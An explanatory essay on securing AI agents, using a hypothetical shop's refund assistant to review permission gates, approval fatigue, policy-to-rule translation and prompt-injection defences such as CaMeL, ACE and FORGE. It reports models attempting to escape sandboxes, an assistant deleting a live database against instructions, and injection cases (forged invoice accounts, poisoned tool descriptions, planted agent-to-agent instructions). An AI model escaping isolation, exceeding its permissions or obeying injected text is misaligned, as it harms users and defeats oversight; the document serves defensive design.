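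Test and live systems should have separate databases and credentials, so that an assistant under test can't cancel real orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an assistant's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers have to configure each new capability. The isolation also has to hold when the model tries to escape. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude models tried to escape their isolated environments in up to 32% of scenarios, and that explicit guardrails cut the attempts by 68% to 96%.

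### What false refusals cost

If customers make 100,000 legitimate requests a day and the gate wrongly refuses 1% of them, it blocks up to 1,000 customers a day. A customer whose problem takes five actions has about a 5% chance of being wrongly refused at least once.

Most refusals will also be mistaken, because most calls are legitimate. Suppose there are also 100 harmful calls a day and the gate stops 95 of them. Staff who review the day's 1,095 refused calls will find that 91% should have gone through, and they will want to loosen the rules.

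A gate can block far more than 1% of legitimate tasks. In Shavit's test, a model listed the permitted tools for each task based on the user's request. Without a gate, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. The list alone reduced this to 9.6% but blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks. Adding limits on arguments and on the order of steps reduced the attack success rate to 2.0%, but the gate then flagged or blocked a call in 40% of legitimate tasks.

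Shavit recovered part of this loss by exempting tools that only look up the user's own data. Many of the false alarms had been lookups, and an attack usually does its damage when the assistant changes or sends something. With the exemption and without the rules on order, the gate blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. These figures assume that the assistant gives up after a refusal, so they may overstate both the gate's safety and how often it obstructs legitimate tasks. A shop with three functions and rules that people have tested should see far fewer false refusals. It can estimate the rate before launch by running recorded conversations through the gate. It would still have to check that each order looked up belongs to the customer asking.

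### Asking a person

Sending doubtful calls to a person may avoid both errors, but only if the reviewer reads the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, then refusing dangerous actions outright, running low-risk ones automatically and referring the rest to a person.

Much of the evidence comes from programming assistants, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, though this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also had a research firm run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who were each asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about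 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue: people stop reading what they approve. A second model that judged the same commands blocked 89% of them.

Anthropic published these results to support making that automatic check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors. Many users also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how assistants handled files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the assistant to approve everything.

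People approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the assistant asks to email a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from raw invoices that the user had said not to send. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when an ordinary prompt described only the next step, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps. When the prompt combined the same facts and stated what the action would do, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two rates may be due to chance.

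Careful review takes longer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the best version. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 referred refunds a day would take about nine hours of staff time, which a large shop could afford.

Having users write rules in advance doesn't seem to be a good substitute for having them approve each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people who approved actions one by one let through 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. But in the first randomised sample, of 94 people, those who had written their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those reviewers did.

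Trident requested the user's approval about once per attacked run on ReplanInject, and only 6% to 9% of its requests showed the attacker's call. A user who approved every request would therefore be right more than nine times out of ten, which is how users get into the habit of approving everything. The shop should refer few refunds to a reviewer and show the reviewer the order, the photograph of the damage and the rule that the refund would break.

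### The argument that better models will make gates unnecessary

A gate costs money, needs upkeep and wrongly refuses some actions. If its purpose is to catch a model's mistakes, it should become less useful as models make fewer of them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers added resets. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets were no longer needed. The article advises developers to keep asking what they can remove.

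Tests of prompt injection in 2026 support this argument. The Decoder reports that no attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and that the model's failure rate on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models without extra safeguards. Shavit tried 20 attacks on GPT-5.2, and all failed. Trident's researchers avoided the newest models because they needed attacks that worked.

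However, a model's score depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo, but 12.9% of attacks succeeded on ReplanInject. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for attacks hidden in outside content. About 3% of these attacks still work, and an attacker can send many emails. More training of the same kind may not close the gap. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks made assistants easier to hijack.

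Models also make harmful mistakes when nobody attacks them. The automatic check caught the public upload, the administrator role and a third case, and Anthropic doesn't mention an attacker in any of them. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

The best argument for refusing every action that no rule permits is that even a perfect model can act on outdated information. If another session refunded order A173 a second ago, the model can't know this until it checks, and the order's status may change again before it acts. *Agent Harness Design* notes that Claude doesn't necessarily know where an application's security boundary lies. It suggests dedicated tools for actions that need such a boundary, and user confirmation for external actions that are hard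 to reverse.

The argument succeeds against some controls. Developers can drop workarounds for weaknesses that models no longer have, and a second model already seems better than a tired person at judging routine commands. But that second model missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The shop has no reason to accept a miss rate like that for a limit it can write as one line of code, such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

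## Turning a written policy into enforceable rules

The shop's policy allows refunds for faulty items within 30 days of delivery. To enforce the time limit, a gate needs a condition such as `today - order.delivered <= 30`, and somebody has to decide whether a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered. A full policy contains dozens of such sentences. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 separate requirements in τ²-bench's 167-line airline policy.

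Engineers can write the rules by hand, ask a second model to judge each call against the policy, or have a model translate the policy into rules that code enforces.

### Writing the rules by hand

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates for the airline tasks. Each is a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows or rejects the call. One blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't permit, another checks baggage charges, another stops changes to the number of passengers, and the last requires the assistant to read a record before changing it.

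With these gates, GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of the tasks, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result is less certain because the researchers did not repeat it. Blocking calls can raise the success rate because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Assistants with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without them did so at most once in 16.

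Reddy and colleagues then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, so a company that looked only at the overall score would have kept the faulty baggage gate. They also used the same 50 tasks to write the gates and to test them, which may have inflated the results.

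### Asking a second model to judge each call

In PolicyGuard, a second model reviews each state-changing tool call before it runs. The model receives the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the assistant what is missing.

This suits requirements such as offering travel insurance and getting an answer, which are hard to check in code because customers can answer in many ways. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. By their labels, though, ten of the 29 need only the lookup, so a gate that can read the database could handle those.

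PolicyGuard raised the share of airline tasks completed on all four attempts from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three assistants reliably passed the 24 tasks in which the right response is to refuse. When GPT-5.4 instead reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its share rose to only 50%.

The reviewer typically took 8 seconds per check with GPT-5.4 and 19 with Gemini. It lengthened the average GPT-5.4 task from 32 to 45 seconds and raised its cost by about a fifth. When Yu and colleagues built a similar reviewer to compare with their own gate, task success did not differ significantly, but conversations took 74% longer with the reviewer. When the reviewer was a small local model, 16% of tasks succeeded on all five attempts, half the rate with the gate.

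The reviewer also makes mistakes. Sonnet accepted the assistant's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, but the airline's system rejected the payment for lack of funds. Gemini blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply wasn't the single word "yes".

### Having a model write the rules

If a model translates the policy once, before launch, people can inspect the result and code can enforce it with little computation per call. Zwerdling and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025). Their system, ToolGuard, uses a model to write checking code for each tool and revise it until it passes tests based on model-generated examples. When Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard on the airline tasks, it helped GPT-5.4 but lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from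 72% to 58% because it blocked many legitimate changes. They attribute this to guards that see only the call's arguments. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes ToolGuard as able to use the conversation history too, so a different configuration might do better.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A model asks the user about ambiguities in the policy, then writes a checking function $p$ and a contract for it. After testing the function, a program verifier tries to prove

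$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. The proof shows that the code meets the contract, but the contract may still misstate the policy. If the model wrote 60 days into both the code and the contract instead of the shop's 30, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check the contract. A model also supplies the function's arguments while the product runs, so a proven function can still receive a wrong value.

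On a benchmark of attacks, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. Using a model to judge each action also cut the rate to zero, but the assistant then completed 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. VeriGuard's earlier validation and testing steps had already brought the attack success rate to zero, so the proof did not reduce it further.

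*LEANGUARD* (2026) writes the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On τ²-bench, its guard stopped 1,702 calls before they ran. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. When the guard refused calls without giving a reason, success fell to 68.9%.

### How NOMOS translates a policy

NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, uses no prover and gives the model much less freedom. A person first prepares a vocabulary of conditions, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`, and writes the code that evaluates each one. The vocabulary for τ²-bench's airline, shop and telephone company has 34 conditions. The model only matches sentences in the policy to conditions and tools. A finished rule has five parts:

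$$r = (\text{id}, \text{type}, \text{tools}, \text{predicate}, \text{clause})$$

A rule's predicate is its condition, and its clause is the policy sentence it enforces. Its type is either a prohibition, which blocks the listed tools while the condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks them until it holds. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through. In NOMOS, preconditions are therefore the preferred type for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

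The translation takes four passes:

1. **Parse.** Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A model proposes rules of the form "block when this condition applies". It goes through the policy five times, and NOMOS later keeps the rules that most of the runs agree on.
3. **Resolve.** Code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

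For example, the model turns the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a proposed rule that prohibits `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The third pass confirms that the tool exists, the condition is in the vocabulary, and the tool accepts the reservation number needed to check the condition. The rule then goes into the gate.

At runtime, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. It does not use the assistant's output as evidence that the customer agreed to a change.

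### What was wrong with the extracted rules

The shop policy in τ²-bench requires the assistant to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their email address, or their name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

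NOMOS finds this defect from a table that lists, for each condition, the tools that can satisfy it. If $T$ is the set of tools a rule blocks and $E$ is the set that can satisfy its condition, the check replaces $T$ with

$$T \setminus E$$

This removes the two lookups from the rule and leaves the other tools blocked. The table shows how many proposed rules had each kind of defect.

| Defect | Airline | Shop |
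|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Requires something that no tool can provide | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the shop candidates for these defects. It then merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few runs, which left 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules.

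To test the checks, the researchers switched them all off and translated a separate batch of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A much stronger model made some of the same errors. Six of its 91 airline candidates needed an argument that the tool didn't take, and one of its finished rules would have blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication, which the airline system has no tool for.

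The checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other requires. They also can't detect a policy sentence that the model skipped. NOMOS proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy.

### What the rules changed

Yu and colleagues ran the airline and shop tasks with and without the gate, using the small open model Gemma 4 26B as the assistant. They counted violations with separate, hand-written sets of 16 airline rules and 11 shop rules. The last column is the number of state-changing calls minus the number of violations.

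| Test | State-changing calls | Violations | Violation rate | Compliant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Shop, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Shop, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

Airline calls fell from 353 to 116, and the gate refused 226 attempts. Compliant calls barely changed, so nearly all the missing calls were violations. The assistant was about as active within the policy as before, which matters because an assistant that never changed anything would have no violations. In the shop, compliant calls rose by more than a quarter, probably because the assistant asked for the missing confirmation after a refusal and tried again.

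The same airline rules had a different effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The gate cut its calls from 413 to 28, but also halved its compliant calls, from 54 to 26. Its task success still doubled, from 22.8% to 46.8%. By Kang and colleagues' count, the right response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse, so an assistant that changed nothing could score close to 48%. Much of Llama's gain therefore probably came from not changing the database.

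With the gate, Gemma's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%. In the shop, its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which may be chance. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose in both, from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for the shop.

The size of these gains depends on how one interprets the rule that the customer must explicitly say "yes" before any change. NOMOS lets each "yes" cover only one attempted change, even if the attempt fails. In one conversation, the customer approved a booking, the booking attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the retry because the "yes" had already been used. The assistant then transferred the customer to a person. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the assistant announced together,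 the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the shop's gain in clean completions nearly disappears.

To look for false refusals, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 109 calls that the gate would have refused in conversations that ended successfully. Claude considered 57 of them permissible. Of these, 48 depended on how "yes" was interpreted. In six of the other nine, the transcripts supported the gate's refusal. The remaining three were cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows.

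### The bill that the gate refused to pay

Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent (Shi and colleagues, 2025) on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma as the assistant for both. In Progent, a model writes permissions for each task from the user's request.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
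| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent came in two tasks about paying bills. In one, the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a named file, and the recipient's account number appears only in that file. Permissions based on the request can't specify the account, so when an attacker's instructions in the file gave a different one, Progent allowed the payment. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who already appear in the transaction history. It blocked the payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked the genuine payment when there was no attack, because the genuine account number wasn't in the request or the transaction history either.

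An earlier version of the banking policy let the assistant pay such a bill after the customer agreed to it. The researchers dropped this because AgentDojo's users give a single instruction and can't answer questions. A real bank could show the customer the account number and ask for approval.

The setup of the comparison somewhat favours NOMOS. AgentDojo comes without a written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after seeing how it affected the attack-free tasks. They could also run only the automatic version of Progent, whereas Progent's own paper reports zero attack success with hand-written permissions. With 16 tasks, the difference between the two systems without attacks may be due to chance.

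NOMOS reports zero successful attacks, counting only those that reached their goal. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the assistant followed the injected instructions but sent the money to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule permits.

The same kind of rule interferes much more with other kinds of legitimate work. On AgentDojo's tasks in the messaging program Slack, it stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the assistant to open a link or message a channel that it found in something it read, and the attacks try to make it do the same thing.

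### Clauses that can't become rules

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies by how exactly they are defined and how firmly a system can enforce them. A list of forbidden words is exact, and code can enforce it every time. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague, so the best available control is a trained classifier that will sometimes be wrong. No deterministic method exists for preventing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so Baracaldo accepts weaker enforcement for such policies.

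She objects to companies that enforce an exact policy only by stating it in the prompt, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of her examples, a programming assistant deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access control could have prevented the deletion.

Suppose the shop's policy also requires the assistant to be courteous, offer reasonable compensation for delays and act in the customer's interest. The gate can't enforce courtesy because it doesn't check replies. A second model could grade each reply for courtesy before the customer reads it, but it would pass some rude replies and fail some courteous ones.

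The shop can make "reasonable" enforceable by replacing it with a number, such as one credit of up to $15 per order. But this changes the policy, and the same limit then applies to a birthday present that came a day late and a freezer that came a month late. The shop could let the assistant pay up to $15 and have staff decide on anything larger.

"In the customer's interest" is even harder to turn into a rule. Whether a customer should repair a kettle or replace it depends on facts that aren't in any database, and the shop may earn more from one answer than the other. Code can enforce some of what the phrase implies, such as never adding a paid extra the customer didn't request, but passing such checks doesn't show that the advice was good.

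A clause that looks exact may be only partly enforceable. The airline requires the assistant to list the details of a change before the customer says "yes". The researchers' hand-written checker checks only for the "yes", because they found no way to verify the list automatically.

### Consistent rules and correct rules

The rule about basic economy flights caused the three refused cabin upgrades. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights but lets any customer change cabin while keeping the same flights. The airline's system uses one tool for both kinds of change, so the rule also blocks every cabin upgrade on a basic economy booking.

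Comparing the extracted rules with the hand-written ones did not reveal the error. The hand-written set matched all 228 airline refusals in that comparison because its author had misread the sentence in the same way. The researchers found the mistake only when Claude disagreed with particular refusals and they went back to the policy.

Whether the rules are complete may matter more than how a system applies them. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts about tool use to a logic program, hand-written code and a language model. With a full set of rules, each judged all 20 scenarios correctly, and results got worse when the researchers removed rules.

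Replaying recorded calls from past conversations through the gate before launch can expose some wrong rules. A rule that refuses most of the calls in conversations that ended well is probably wrong. Replay doesn't require running the model, and because the gate is deterministic, it makes the same decisions on those calls as it would in production.

Yu and colleagues caught a serious error this way. The telephone company's policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model had turned this into a rule against sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time one should be sent. The rule passed every structural check, but on replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The same condition applied to the tool that restores a suspended line, where it blocked none of 44 calls, so the researchers could keep that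 part of the rule.

NOMOS flags a tool's rule if the rule refuses at least 90% of that tool's calls during replay. The cabin rule refused a smaller share, so NOMOS did not flag it. A company should therefore read a sample of the refused calls as well as the totals. It should also expect some refusals to be right, since a conversation can end well even if one call broke the policy. Replay can't show what the assistant would have done after a refusal, because the recorded conversation continues regardless.

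Counting refusals also can't reveal a missing rule, because no call is refused for breaking it. Of the 40 violations that got through the gate in the shop test, 21 broke two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. One limits which card or account may receive a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one. The hand-written checker also missed both clauses until an audit of individual calls exposed them.

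## Fixing the steps before the model acts

A gate can block a $400 refund, but the model in the shop's assistant still chooses the next step after reading each result. This open loop, which researchers often call ReAct, handles unforeseen cases well. If `lookup_order` shows two kettles on the order, the model can ask which one broke, even though no programmer planned for the question. But the model can also skip the lookup, or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in an email, because everything it reads can affect its next choice.

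Engineers can limit a model's choice of steps by writing the steps in code before launch, or by having a model plan each task before it reads any text from outsiders.

### A fixed workflow in Agent Script

In a fixed workflow, code sets the order of the steps and calls the model only at marked points. One example is Agent Script, a language for building assistants on Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Early versions relied on prompts such as "do X, then Y, then Z". The engineer Elijah ben Izzy writes in *Agentforce's Agent Script* that these prompts were hard to trust once they controlled logins and permissions.

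An assistant written in Agent Script is made up of subagents, each of which handles one part of the work. A subagent has three blocks. The code in `before_reasoning` runs before the model receives any input, the `reasoning` block mixes code with instructions to the model, and the code in `after_reasoning` runs after the model responds. The shop could check the customer's login in the first block, let the model discuss the fault in the second, and move on to the refund in the third if the order qualifies.

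A script can also attach a condition to an action with the words `available when`. While the condition is false, the platform leaves the action out of the list of tools it gives the model. This enforces an order, because the model can't call the payment function until an earlier check has made the condition true.

Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer:

1. The assistant asks for the source account, the destination account and the amount until it has all three, and rejects amounts of zero or less.
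2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit.
3. Code fetches the balance and checks that it covers the amount.
4. If every check has passed, the variable `validation_passed` is true and `execute_transfer` appears in the model's list.

The variable starts as false, and any failed check sets it back to false. If the amount is over the limit, the model tells the customer they can send the maximum, split the transfer or contact support. Splitting the transfer makes sense only if the limit applies to single payments, so a bank that wanted to cap the total would need another rule. The transfer takes its accounts and amount from the stored variables, so the model can't change them in the final call.

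These checks don't catch every error. If a model turns the customer's words into stored values and stores $50 when the customer said $15, the transfer can still pass every check. The script also fetches the balance only once, to save calls, so the figure may be out of date by the time the money moves. The bank's payment system has to check the balance again.

### Mistakes that reopen the choice

Only code should set the variable that unlocks an action, and the guide warns against letting the model do it. If the model sets `validation_passed`, its own assessment of the conversation determines when the transfer becomes available.

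If a developer marks an action with `is_displayable: True`, the platform leaves the reasoning loop as soon as the model decides to show that action's output, so `after_reasoning` and any checks in it never run. Salesforce describes this as known behaviour and advises developers to move essential logic into the `before_reasoning` block of the next subagent. Logic moved there can still update a record or choose the next step, but it runs too late to keep the output from the customer.

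An action can also run repeatedly, because the platform doesn't hide it after the first call. If `validation_passed` is still true after a transfer and nothing in the instructions prevents a repeat, the model may send the money again. The script should set the variable to false as part of the transfer, or use a second variable to record that the transfer has run. If a developer puts a payment in `before_reasoning`, it could go out several times in one conversation without the model choosing to send it, because that code runs when the customer enters the subagent, after every tool call and on every new message.

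A fixed workflow also covers only the requests that somebody foresaw. Salesforce recommends leaving open-ended support questions to the model.

### A permitted payment to the wrong account

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper tells an assistant to pay the kettle supplier's latest invoice, which arrived by email. An attacker has sent an email that looks like the supplier's but gives a different account number. The assistant reads the attacker's email and makes one payment, as the bookkeeper asked, but the money goes to the attacker. Neither a list that permits payments below a certain amount nor a workflow that fixes the order of the steps would stop this payment.

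*SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack needs no hidden instruction, since a false account number is enough. A defence therefore has to protect both the choice of steps (the control flow) and the values passed between them (the data flow).

### Six patterns and what they leave open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an assistant that reads untrusted text. In all six, the guiding principle is that once a model has read such text, the text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the assistant can do. Untrusted text still has some influence under every pattern.

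In the action-selector pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed menu and never sees the results, so text in them can't affect it. The customer's own message still determines which action the model picks.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model fixes its list of calls before reading any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

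With **map-reduce**, a separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a narrow result, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document may be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

Like Trident, the **Dual LLM** pattern keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. This privileged model calls the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the text. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can pass on without seeing the contents. In the bookkeeper's case, the attacker's email still determines the account number in that variable.

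In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models. Untrusted text can still change the values the program handles and, if the program has branches, which ones it runs.

**Context-minimisation** guards against hostile users. For example, a customer might ask for a quote on a car and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the host program deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The demand for a discount can still influence the query, but it can't directly influence the wording of the offer.

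### CaMeL: following each value to its source

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it fixes a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier. For the bookkeeper's request, the privileged model might write this program:

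```
email   = latest_email(sender="Kettle supplier")
account = ask_quarantined("account number", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined("amount due", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

The privileged model has received the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. When a line requires understanding text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer as a value of a fixed type.

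The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Tags carry over to anything computed from the value, so `account` has the email as a source. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it. Someone has to write these policies in Python and maintain them. The shop's policy could allow payments only to accounts that came from its own supplier records or from the bookkeeper. The account in the attacker's email fails this test, so the program can stop or ask her to approve the payment.

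CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but it also stops a lot of legitimate work. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the same models without a defence. The share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. One reason is that small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, in one model's case 68% of the time. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens as the unprotected assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a slightly lower ratio, nearly three, with GPT-4o.

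Fixing the steps in advance lowers task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without any policies on values, so that only the fixed program constrained the assistants. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Those two models also had less to gain from CaMeL's protection. When they were unprotected on a version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

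The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives this warning some support. A selection of existing test attacks all failed against a recent model with no defence, but 17.5% of newly generated ones succeeded. With CaMeL, 2.5% succeeded and the model completed 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, a rival defence, 7.5% succeeded and the model completed 90% of the tasks. A company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for sorting email and CaMeL for paying invoices.

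CaMeL's protection can also fail when one assistant gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in its database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants over Slack. The database assistant and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification assistant, which treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra email. On the AgentDojo version, individually protected assistants let through 0.2% of attacks for this reason. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero.

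### Abstract-Concrete-Execute: planning without seeing the tools

CaMeL's planner reads the descriptions of the available tools, and an attacker may have written one of them. In *ACE*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Mallick and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to compare taxi fares from two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave out MetroHail. The planning model in IsolateGPT, an earlier secure design, followed that instruction, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

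Abstract-Concrete-Execute (ACE) prevents this by splitting the work into three phases:

1. **Abstract.** A model sees the user's request but not the installed tools. It invents the tools it would need, such as `FileReader` and `EmailSender`, and writes a short program that uses them.
2. **Concrete.** A model compares each invented tool with each plausible installed tool, one pair at a time, and decides whether the installed tool can do the job. QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail because the model never reads the two together. Code then checks the whole plan for leaks.
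3. **Execute.** Each tool runs in its own isolated environment with only the data and permissions it needs. The program treats the results as data.

The leak check uses labels such as "medical", "financial" and "personal". If $L(x)$ is the set of labels on a value and $C(f)$ is the set that tool $f$ may receive, each call must satisfy

$$L(x_1) \cup L(x_2) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n) \subseteq C(f)$$

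ACE rejects a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email tool cleared only for personal data, and it does so before any step runs. CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so it can use facts that are unknown at the start, such as the actual recipient, but it may have to stop a task halfway.

None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark got ACE to run the attacker's tool. ACE called the right tool in 60% to 85% of those cases, depending on the model. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, an attacker's tool ran three times, each time because it suited the user's request. Both benchmarks use simulated tools and don't check whether the answer is correct. On a third benchmark that does check answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got between 80% and 100% of the tasks right, in 11 to 21 seconds and for $0.01 to $0.55 per request. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025,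 so current ones would probably do better.

ACE keeps a malicious tool from changing the plan, but the tool can still return a false answer. For example, QuickRide could falsely report its fare as $5, and the program would pass the number on.

### FORGE: blocking a leak without fixing the steps

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, leave the open loop in place and track what may have influenced each action. Their program, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones it may depend on. One of its rules reads:

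`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

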